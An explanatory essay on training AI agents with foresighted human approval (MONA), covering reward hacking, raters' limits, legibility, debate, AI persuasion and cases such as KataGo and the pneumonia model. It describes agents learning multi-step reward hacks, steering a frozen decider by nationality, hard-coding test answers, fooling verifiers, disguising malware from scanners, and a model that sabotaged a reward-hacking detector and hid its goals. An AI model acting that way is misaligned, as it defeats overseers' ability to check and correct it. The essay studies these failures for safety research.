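1. **The rater imagines taking over.** She predicts how she would finish the task herself and approves an action if it would help her. The agent can then learn only steps that fit a plan she could carry out.
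2. **The rater predicts the action's value with the agent carrying on.** She has to see why the action helps, but does not need to be able to finish the job. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases.
3. **The rater delegates the prediction.** She might commission a research team or open a prediction market, in which people bet on the outcome. This lets the agent learn more strategies, but the rater now has to trust the forecasters.
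4. **The rater finishes the task in a simulation.** Her result becomes the approval. A hack that she would never complete earns nothing, but the agent can gain by steering her towards completing one without noticing.
5. **The agent finishes the task in a simulation.** This is close to ordinary training. It protects only against hacks that exploit some feature of the real world that the simulation lacks.
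6. **The agent finishes the task in reality.** If the rater then calculates approval from the final reward as ordinary training would, MONA is ordinary training under another name.

The loan task tests the fourth method. The researchers gave each summary to a frozen model, one that no longer learned, let it decide on the loan, and used the resulting reward as approval for the summary. This seemed sensible because the agent could no longer gain by coordinating with its own later decisions.

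Hacking returned even though the frozen model had never learned to cooperate with the agent. The agent learned to write summaries that led the model to decide by nationality. It only had to find out what influenced the decision, and training rewarded it for doing so because approval came from a result and didn't require a rater to think the summary was good.

Liang and colleagues' simulated hindsight belongs near this end of the list, so it can restore the incentive MONA removes when agents take many steps. Farquhar and colleagues think that for very capable systems it will be safer to rely on foresight and deal with single-step hacks by other means, such as amplified oversight.

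A rater can still see some results. In the discussion below the post by Farquhar and colleagues, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, considers an agent that books a restaurant table on a website. He would let the rater see the page that each click opens, since this seems safe and would prevent many silly mistakes. If she carelessly approves a click on the menu, she can approve going back on the next step. The agent might be a little inefficient, but it would still book the table.

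Another suggestion in the same discussion was to have a weaker, more trustworthy model make the decisions and to train a stronger one to give advice that the weaker model rates highly. The reply was that this fails if the weaker model also learns from results. It would learn to accept whatever the stronger model proposed, because the proposals worked, and would no longer limit what the stronger model could do. A rater who tracks which baffling suggestions succeed could likewise start approving suggestions without understanding them.

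### Ngo's objection

Approval based on an action's expected future effects may bring back the problem that short-sighted training was meant to remove. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued this in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020), several years before MONA, and Filan raised it with Lindner in their interview.

A rater who approves an action in advance has to imagine its outcome and judge that. If she would misjudge the real outcome, she may misjudge the imagined one too. In an example Filan takes from Ngo, an AI system is writing a book. The rater reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest, which turns out to be propaganda in favour of AI. She approves the paragraph anyway, whether because she doesn't recognise the propaganda, is persuaded by it, or expects the book to sell well. The agent is then rewarded for the first step of a multi-step hack, even though it was trained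 to optimise only one step ahead.

Lindner concedes that such behaviour could be optimal under MONA, but replies that training is unlikely to find it. Training improves an agent through many small changes, each of which has to earn more reward than the behaviour it replaces. An agent that already planned to deceive its rater could work out which first step would win her approval, but training does not particularly encourage an agent without such a plan to form one. The preparations for a hack usually look odd, so a rater who does not understand them will tend to score them below ordinary work.

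Filan was not convinced. He imagined an AI system that makes chemicals and happens to produce one that leaves its rater slightly woozy and content. She foresees that the product will please her, so she approves. A slightly stronger version then earns slightly more approval, and so on, without the system having to plan anything. Filan admitted the story was unrealistic. Lindner had no argument against it as it stood, but said the future reward was leaking into the approval, because the rater was treating her own later approval as a sign that the action was good.

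The two of them worked out that the danger depends on what the rater foresees:

| What the rater foresees | Effect on the first step of a hack |
|---|---|
| Neither the high reward nor the harm | It looks pointless and earns no approval |
| The high reward but not the harm | It earns approval, and the agent learns the hack |
| Both the high reward and the harm | She disapproves |

Lindner considers the middle case unlikely for a person thinking a plan through, because it is hard to foresee that a plan will succeed without noticing how. Filan's best counterexample is an agent that sets up a company and instructs it to make a profit. The rater can correctly predict that the company will be profitable without knowing how. Prediction markets are vulnerable for the same reason. In the loan task, traders might notice that the summaries reveal nationality and bet on a high score without telling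 anyone why.

Ngo's objection refutes the idea that a short horizon is enough by itself. Lindner's reply is persuasive when raters approve an action because they can see how it would lead to a good result. It is much less persuasive when raters trust a forecast of the result, and developers who want more capable agents will be tempted to give raters better forecasts. Any forecasting tool that predicts success without showing how it comes about moves the rater from the top row of the table to the middle one.

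### Approval from a trained model

In the camera experiment, the approval came from a strategy that the researchers had computed using the true goal. A developer of a real system would have no such strategy and would probably train a model to supply the approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in the same grid. It is a preprint by a single independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed.

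Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of the agent's actions. One predicted the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, and the other predicted the probability that it was part of a hack. Heath used the difference between the two probabilities as approval. These are the results for the best version and the two original methods.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
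|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Google DeepMind released, and Heath did not repeat the training that produced it. The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it also rarely did the task.

This is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, enough for about thirty full-length attempts, whereas the original runs took around a million steps. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that longer training might produce either competence or hacking. Most configurations had only one run. The classifiers also learned from examples with the hacks labelled, information developers would not have in the situations MONA is meant for.

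With perfect approval, the method almost always works in this grid, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in how far real approval falls short. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped to demonstrate MONA in realistic settings but had not managed to, because training language models over many steps was still too unreliable when they started. By mid-2025 he thought it would be much easier. In the discussion of their post, Farquhar and colleagues say that the core team has moved on to other work and would like others to take this up.

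### Where the protection stops

Single-step hacks remain possible. In the programming task, an agent sometimes wrote a solution that recognised each test and returned the expected answer instead of solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs, an ordinary fix that worked because they knew what to look for.

The method also does not rule out multi-step hacks. An agent might take the first step of one because that step looked good for other reasons, and then need to plan only a short way ahead to exploit it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, because few plans that look good and end badly are easy to find by accident. They worry more about an agent that has acquired its own goals and takes a step now that commits it to pursuing them later. Training would not reward this, but it might not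 prevent it.

AI systems in January 2025 had limited power to do harm, and developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking, so Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for those systems. They advised better monitoring first, and expected MONA to become necessary, though not sufficient, once agents could hide their reward hacking or resist correction.

Farquhar and colleagues made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable. Suppose an agent learning to make money online discovers that it can extort people with malicious software. A basic scanner would probably catch the software. But if developers penalise the agent in ordinary training whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to disguise the software instead of giving up the scheme. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which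 kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves the resistant ones. A MONA agent would get no reward for the disguise, because a rater who had never thought about disguised software would see no reason to prefer it.

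## What the ceiling costs in performance, and how far it can be raised

An agent that learns only recognisable strategies will nearly always score lower on measured results than one trained directly on those results. Farquhar and colleagues call this "more or less true by definition", because MONA, unlike ordinary training, does not maximise the measured total. How much the agent's real performance also drops depends on the task.

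### Why a lower score need not mean a worse agent

Let s_G again be the strategy that training on measured outcomes selects, and s_H the one that training on approval selects. Since G = Q + e, where e is the measurement error, the true cost of the ceiling is

Q(s_G) − Q(s_H) = [G(s_G) − G(s_H)] − [e(s_G) − e(s_H)]

The first bracket is the drop in the measured score, which a developer can observe. The second is how much more the measurement overstates the value of the agent trained on outcomes than that of the agent trained on approval. Suppose the five invented strategies are available again, except D, which fools the raters. Training on outcomes selects E, which has a measured value of 12 and a true value of −50. Training on approval selects B, whose measured and true values are both 8. The measured score drops by 4, but E's measurement is 62 points too high and B's is exact. The drop in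 true value is therefore 4 − 62 = −58, which means that the agent trained on approval is better by 58 points despite its lower score.

In Go the score measures strength without error, so any lost score is lost strength. Elsewhere the measured drop will tend to overstate the loss in performance, because a search for high scores favours strategies whose scores are much too high. To find the true loss, a developer needs a better measurement that neither agent trained on. Farquhar and colleagues had one for programming, and by that measure the MONA agent wrote the better code.

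### Where the loss is small, large or unknown

| Kind of task | Examples | Cost of relying on raters |
|---|---|---|
| Raters judge well | Rewriting a letter, booking a table | Small |
| A program can check the result | A maths problem with a known answer, a game of chess | Large |
| Neither | Directing a research programme, running a company for ten years | Unknown |

When raters judge well, they already recognise most good strategies, so the ceiling excludes few of them. When a program can check the result, it can score millions of attempts and reward baffling solutions as readily as familiar ones. Replacing the program with raters would lose both advantages. It would also add little protection if the check covers everything that matters, because a harmful strategy could not score well under that check.

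Heath uses automated scientific research to illustrate the difficulty when neither condition holds. An overseer who rewards statistically significant results encourages false discoveries, but one who rewards only compliance with a preregistered plan may restrict the agent too much for it to discover anything.

Nobody can measure the loss in such cases directly, because proving that an unrecognised research strategy was better than the approved one would require a trustworthy measure of good research, and a developer who had one could train on it. Researchers can only imitate the situation, by using questions with known answers and handicapping the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan, describes two ways to do this, neither of them satisfactory. Hiding information from a human judge reproduces only part of the gap, because a far more capable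 agent would also reason better than she does and might be more persuasive. Using a weaker AI model as the judge can handicap it so much that its verdicts are mostly noise.

### Training on answers that a program can check

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1*, a report on language models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained one of them, R1-Zero, without human ratings. A program compared the model's answers to maths problems with the known answers, ran its code against tests, and checked that it used the required format. During training, R1-Zero's success rate on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek preferred these simple rules to a learned reward model because a model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes during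 large-scale training.

The method also works on a small scale. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained an old and much smaller model, Llama-2-7b-chat, on about 8,000 school maths problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The model's accuracy on new problems rose from 9.6 to 57 per cent.

These figures compare a model before and after training, so they do not measure how well it would have done with human raters. A rater with the answer key, for example, would give the same scores as the program, only more slowly. But the figures indicate how much performance a developer could lose by insisting on human judgement where an exact check exists. The best models have since far outperformed R1, but their developers combine several kinds of training and rarely publish what each contributes.

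A known answer provides an exact check of whether a calculation is right. Software tests are a less exact check, because a program can pass all of them and still contain a security hole that nobody tested for.

### Judging each step or only the final answer

Raters do not always do worse than an automatic check, even in mathematics. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared rewarding the steps of a solution with rewarding its final answer. If only the answer matters, they recommend rewarding the answer, because that takes far fewer human labels. If the reasoning also has to be right, they recommend feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitates it. The two aims differ because a solution can reach the correct number through two mistakes that cancel out, and a program that checks only the number will mark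 it correct.

Lightman and colleagues used harder, competition-style problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained one reward model on people's verdicts on individual steps and another on whether the final answer was correct. Each model then picked the solution it rated highest out of 1,860 for each problem. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78 per cent of the problems, compared with 72 per cent for the model trained on answers. The two models had different training data, but training on steps also worked better in a smaller comparison that controlled for this.

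Rating each step gives more information than checking only the final answer. If a solution goes wrong at step 14 of 20, checking the answer shows only that there is an error, while a rater can identify the step. This advantage can outweigh the ceiling when raters understand the steps, as they did in this experiment, which did not test steps whose merit no rater could see. DeepSeek tried step-by-step reward models while developing R1 but abandoned them, partly because it is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct and partly because the model being trained exploited the reward model.

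Uesato and colleagues sensibly conclude from their results that final outcomes tend to be a better source of reward than judgements of the process when success can be measured reliably and completely, and a worse one otherwise.

### The price of answers people can follow

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on school maths, rewarding it only for correct final answers, which a program checked. As the model's accuracy rose, its solutions grew longer and began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. Human contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was right. They were reliable on the model's early solutions but became slower and less accurate as training went on, especially on problems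 the model often got wrong, where people most need to catch mistakes.

To prevent this, the researchers set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover then trains in two roles. In its "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
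3. A new verifier trains on a mixture of old and new solutions, including those that fooled the previous verifier, and the next round begins.

By the end of training, the contractors could judge the helpful solutions as well as they had judged the early ones, and the model's answers were much more accurate than at the start. But they were less accurate than after training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee report 60 per cent accuracy with the tax and 80 per cent without it. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, and when DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly.

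Kim and Lee think developers can avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. They train a "solver" for correctness alone. A "translator" then rewrites the solver's work in a form that a verifier can check, and is penalised if it changes the answer. In their test the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time and scored 56.9 per cent, against the solver's 57. A single model trained by a method like Kirchner and colleagues' scored only 22.3 per cent. The result is encouraging but preliminary. Kim and Lee did not ask people to judge the translations. They also acknowledge that the single model could not reason privately before writing its proof, which could have been another main cause of its poor score.

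The legibility tax is related to the performance lost to the ceiling, but differs from it. Both methods reward correct answers and use known answers to teach the verifier which solutions are wrong. They make answers easier to check, which Kirchner and colleagues explicitly distinguish from explaining how the model reached them. That is enough in mathematics, where a valid proof is valid however someone found it, but a ten-year business plan has no such proof. If a solver had learned to make such plans from profits alone, a translator would be writing a readable case for a plan that no rater had needed to approve.

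### Google DeepMind's assessment

Google DeepMind's April 2025 plan discusses how much performance an agent loses under several designs that limit how hard it optimises. One of them, the quantiliser, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of its options. If a fraction p of all its options are harmful, the probability that it picks a harmful one is at most p/q. If one option in 10,000 is harmful and q is 1 per cent, that probability is at most 1 per cent, even if the harmful option scores highest.

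This protection lowers the quantiliser's performance on every task, including harmless ones. Suppose a chess position offers 40 legal moves and only one wins. An agent that picks at random from the top 10 per cent, or four moves, plays the winning move a quarter of the time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rejects such designs as unlikely to be worthwhile because they restrict planning and execution uniformly.

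Approval restricts an agent more selectively. An agent trained on a chess master's approval loses performance only in positions where she can't see why the one winning move wins. The plan therefore describes short-sighted training with approval as more promising, though it leaves open whether the result can be made competitive.

The evidence for this hope was thin. The plan describes MONA as the notable exception to a lack of tests in frontier systems, but MONA's experiments covered only two-step tasks and a small grid. Four of MONA's authors also helped to write the plan. The plan's judgement that quantilisers give up too much performance seems right for most commercial uses, but its view of MONA is better read as a research bet.

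Another argument in the plan is that software developers can often recognise that a test covers an important unusual case, even one they would never have thought to test. Suppose an agent proposes testing a calendar program on the year 1900. A developer might have tested only 2023 and 2024, but she will approve the test once she remembers that 1900 was not a leap year although it is divisible by four. The claim is plausible, and for tests like this one it hardly needs an experiment. It applies less to tests whose purpose depends on facts the developer has never learned.

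### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Raters who lack knowledge may be able to acquire it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, later published in PNAS), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people chess ideas that AlphaZero had discovered.

The researchers first searched the activity inside AlphaZero's neural network for patterns associated with particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and if another AI system could learn to use it from examples. For each remaining pattern, or concept, they selected chess positions in which it determined the best move.

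Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, which puts them among the best players in the world. They first chose moves in a set of positions. Then they studied AlphaZero's moves in the same positions, along with the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they chose moves in new positions involving the same concepts. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero had also chosen it.

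| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further, to a square where a pawn could chase it away, and then back to the grandmaster's square. The detour lured the pawn forward, which weakened the shelter around the enemy king and made a later queen sacrifice possible. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster understood the point and called the move clever.

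The samples were small. Each stage had four positions for each of three or four concepts, so most of these percentages are based on 12 positions, and the fourth grandmaster's improvement was one more correct move out of 16. Together, the four players found 13 correct moves out of 52 before the lesson and 24 afterwards. No control group solved the same positions without the lesson, and the later positions may have been easier. The lesson also failed to teach at least one concept. One player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected its move in a related position afterwards.

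However, the test was harder than a rater's job, because the grandmasters had to find the move themselves, while a rater would only have to approve the move when an agent proposed it. The grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes before choosing another. The study is therefore decent evidence that experts can learn to recognise some strategies that were previously above the ceiling.

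AlphaZero learned those strategies from the results of its games, so this way of raising the ceiling starts with an agent that had no ceiling. That is safe in chess, but in other fields a developer would have to train such an agent in isolation and teach its ideas to raters before those raters help train the agent it deploys. If the isolated agent had learned something harmful that scores well, raters might learn to approve of it.

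### Help from critics and debaters

Amplified oversight would raise the ceiling by helping raters with each judgement, so they wouldn't need lessons on every new idea. Google DeepMind's plan gives the example of an AI system that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to check. If a second AI system points to a few suspicious lines, a lawyer can quickly judge whether they contain a flaw.

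The critic may also be wrong, so another system can criticise the criticism. This leads to debate, in which two copies of an AI system try to expose flaws in each other's answers before a human judge. Suppose an argument depends on ten claims, each of which depends on ten more, and so on for five levels, with 100,000 claims at the bottom. The debaters pursue only the claim they disagree about at each level, so the judge has to consider only five claims, one at each level.

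In theory, debate could achieve a lot. A judge with limited computing time can check solutions to problems in the class NP. With ideal debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger. But debate works only if refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one. A dishonest debater can break an argument into many parts, one of which is false, without either side knowing which. The honest debater then has to guess, and with 100,000 parts the guess will almost certainly be wrong.

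*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* summarises the experiments up to early 2025, and their results are mixed. Raters with an AI critic found more bugs in code than raters without one. Debate has a weaker record. In two early studies with human debaters, it did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In a later study, it improved accuracy when the debaters were strong humans but not when they were GPT-4. In another, training models to debate raised an AI judge's accuracy by about 4 per cent. Many of these experiments used a reading test in which the judge could not see the whole text. In experiments where the judge was a weaker model with the same information as the debaters, debate did not significantly outperform asking the judge directly. Current models debate better than GPT-4 did, so these results may understate what is now possible.

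Raters may never be able to recognise some strategies, however good their helpers are. An agent might act on a statistical pattern in a huge dataset, or on a concept it learned from experience that has no short description in words. The plan says that amplified oversight should take such reasons into account but does not explain how. In these cases, an honest agent could tell its rater only that the action has worked before, and the rater would be back to judging by results.

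### Explanation and persuasion

If the agent itself explains its strategy to the rater, training can improve the explanation instead of the strategy. Write H(s, x) for the rater's estimate of strategy s after she has read explanation x. The agent can choose both, so each strategy competes with the highest score that any explanation can win for it:

H*(s) = max over x of H(s, x)

Suppose again that a good explanation raises C from 3 to 9. E, the harmful strategy, starts at 1, so it can't outscore C unless an explanation adds more than 8 points. Whether amplified oversight preserves the protection therefore depends on whether true explanations help good strategies more than false ones help bad strategies.

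*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current models are. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation in which a human or an AI system tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them, and could win cash prizes.

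The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points. After the debaters practised against the AI that beat them and studied what it would have said in their place, the AI still led by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, AI increased charity donations, relative to an unrelated chat, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

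The advantage seems to come mainly from volume. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

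That is worrying for anyone who wants AI systems to explain themselves to raters, but the study did not test raters. Its participants gave opinions on political questions with no agreed right answer, so a change of mind was not necessarily a mistake. They were not professionals judging work in their own field, and they had no second AI system to point out false claims. The AI systems were instructed to persuade, whereas an agent in training would have to learn to do so by being rewarded for it. The persuasion was also far from total, since only 48 per cent of people who began by opposing a position supported it after talking to an AI.

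AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less), which suggests that expertise may help raters less than one would hope. Months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but this doesn't protect raters, because they assign the reward right after reading the explanation.

The study by Kirchner and colleagues comes closer to a rater's situation, because its contractors judged whether solutions were correct. As the sneaky prover trained, its mistakes became subtler and the contractors caught fewer of them, although the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws. The verifiers became harder to fool over successive rounds when they had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier had only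 a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily. A judge can evidently learn to resist a much stronger system, at least in school maths, where the trainers know which solutions are wrong.

Developers can take some precautions. They can limit the length of explanations, since much of their persuasiveness seems to come from volume, though when Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length, it still persuaded as well as the coached debaters. They can reward a separate critic for finding flaws, so that raters read more than the agent's account. They can also test whether explanations have taught raters anything, as Schut and colleagues did by giving grandmasters new positions without AlphaZero's help. A rater who has only learned to trust the agent should do no better than before. But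 the test needs cases with known answers, which are missing for the tasks where raters most need help.

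## What it costs to deploy strategies nobody can check or explain

A developer whose raters cannot follow an agent's strategy, even with help, could still deploy the strategy because it has worked so far. The risk depends largely on whether anyone can check the result. People can sometimes check a result without being able to explain the strategy, or the reverse, so there are four combinations.

| | Explainable | Not explainable |
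|---|---|---|
| Checkable | A quicker delivery route | A machine-checked proof that nobody can follow |
| Hard to check | Advice on policies that take decades to work | Prescribing rules that nobody understands, with side effects that take years to appear |

The delivery route needs no special safeguard, because a driver can time it and see on a map why it is quicker. In each of the other three cells, people lack something they would normally rely on.

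### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by a model it had not released. The manuscripts concern 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that "many" of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

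Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42 per cent, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it at about a third. Either way, most of the results had no machine check when they came out. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Leech and colleagues report that 14 more had needed repairs by 10 October. That makes 17 of the 722 in four days, and few people can have read most of the others by then.

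Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of OpenAI's results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Experts would have to check those by reading them, and some are very hard to read and, for now, remain unchecked and unexplained. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

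A Lean version can make such a manuscript checkable, and producing one is quickly getting faster. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took 11 days in September 2026 to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and said in November that it could now do this in 30 hours. Another company, Axiom Math, translated the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Mathematicians had already relied on this result for years, although no human had fully understood it.

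A computer can accept a formal version of a proof even when the written proof is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a faulty proof of this that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, and asked for a Lean version of the argument. The model returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, which passed the computer's check although the written proof still contained the error.

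Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One step in the paper is supposed to control m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean code uses a different calculation and needs m + 5 derivatives, so it proves a weaker result. They say the Lean code does not establish that the paper's argument is right, but they do not claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

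The formal statement can also differ from the question that mathematicians wanted answered, so somebody has to check that the two match, even if nobody understands the proof. Leech and colleagues write that nobody had yet confirmed this match for the formal statements in the October release. They are less worried about the release's result on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so an expert can read it and see what the computer has checked.

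Under those conditions, rewarding an agent for proofs that pass the check is fairly safe, and limiting it to strategies human raters can recognise would mainly hold it back. Few other tasks have a success condition that fits in nine lines and covers everything people care about.

### Advice that people can follow but cannot test

Suppose an agent advises a government to pay for nursery places for all three-year-olds, because children who learn to talk and share early do better at school and earn more as adults. Any minister can follow the argument. But finding out whether the advice was good takes about 25 years. By then the economy and the schools will have changed too, and nobody can observe how the country would have done without the policy.

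The government could check part of the argument sooner by opening the nurseries in randomly chosen towns first and comparing how well children there read at seven with those in other towns. This would test whether the nurseries improve reading, but not whether the benefit lasts until adulthood.

A convincing explanation is a poor substitute for a test. In the 1980s, doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack, because these heartbeats were known to precede sudden death. The reasoning was easy to follow, and many cardiologists accepted it. When researchers later compared the drugs with a placebo in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients given either of two drugs died at a higher rate than those given the placebo.

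The ceiling would not have kept out those drugs, because raters would have approved of them. When nobody can test advice, an agent trained on approval has an incentive to find the argument that raters like best. The invented strategy D, which looks good but is poor, could then stay in use for decades. So a developer who insists that an agent explain itself still needs some way to check its recommendations.

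### When people can neither check nor explain

Suppose an agent sets the rules for prescribing antibiotics in a large hospital system. It switches patients between drugs in a pattern that no specialist can understand, and infections fall by a fifth in the first year. The pattern may be a real discovery, or it may be breeding resistant bacteria that will spread in ten years. Nobody can tell which from the early results, and without knowing why the pattern works, nobody knows which warning signs to look for.

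The ceiling is intended for this case. Raters would not have approved the switching, so the hospital would have missed a discovery if the switching was one, but would have avoided the resistant bacteria if it wasn't.

The evidence that strategies nobody can check or explain do harm in practice is indirect. Developers and researchers have documented many cases in which a good average score concealed harmful or faulty behaviour. These cases support limiting agents to strategies raters can recognise if people were unable to recognise the behaviour as bad, but if they had merely not seen it, better monitoring might be enough.

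### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it, and these won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo rather than by playing well. In the best-known version of the attack, the opponent gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounds it. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late to save the stones.

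The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training. Human experts could learn it and beat such programs consistently without a computer's help. KataGo remained vulnerable even after its training included games against the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including repeated rounds of such training and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents.

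No expert had noticed the weakness in KataGo's ordinary games, because competent opponents do not play in the way that exposes it. Yet a decent amateur looking at the board could see that the ring of stones was in trouble. Limiting KataGo to strategies human raters can recognise would probably not have prevented the weakness, because raters can mark down a blunder only in positions that come up in training.

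The example of the Go program KataGo counts against relying on an unexplained strategy's record. Its results against strong players were excellent, but they did not show how it would do against an opponent looking for its mistakes. An agent that negotiates contracts or guards a computer network will meet such opponents. If people understand the agent's strategy, they can at least ask what assumptions about the other side it depends on.

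### The pneumonia model that got asthma backwards

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. The most accurate model, a neural network, scored 0.86 on a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A simpler statistical model scored 0.77. Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, described this work with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

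Another model, which learned readable rules from the same records, included the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew the rule was dangerously wrong as medical advice, but the pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them.

A correct prediction can lead to a harmful decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 in 100 patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 20 in 100 would die with ordinary care, but the hospital sends them all to intensive care, where only 5 in 100 die. A model trained on the hospital's records will rank patients with asthma as lower risk. If the hospital then sends them home, at least 20 in 100 will die. Testing the model on more of the same hospital's records would not expose the mistake, because the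 patients with asthma in those records also received intensive care.

The researchers decided against using the neural network. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they worried about similar errors that no readable rule had revealed. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that was about as accurate and that lets a doctor see how each factor changes the predicted risk. This model had learned the same thing about asthma, and something similar about a history of chest pain.

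Doctors recognised the error as soon as they saw the rule, but the form of the neural network had hidden it from them. This is the best evidence here for requiring explanations, because the measured results looked excellent and people found the problem by reading the model. It also supports the ceiling, though less directly, since the model predicted outcomes and was not an agent. A doctor would have refused to approve sending a patient with asthma home, while a reward for accurate predictions encouraged the model to treat that patient as low-risk.

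### Cheating that spread to other behaviour

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), they gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks they knew allowed such cheating. One way to cheat was to end the test program early so that it reported success.

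When the model learned to cheat during training, it also began to misbehave in ways that had earned no reward. The researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. In about half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear well behaved while hiding those goals. Ordinary preference training afterwards made it behave well in conversation, but it still often misbehaved when working as an agent.

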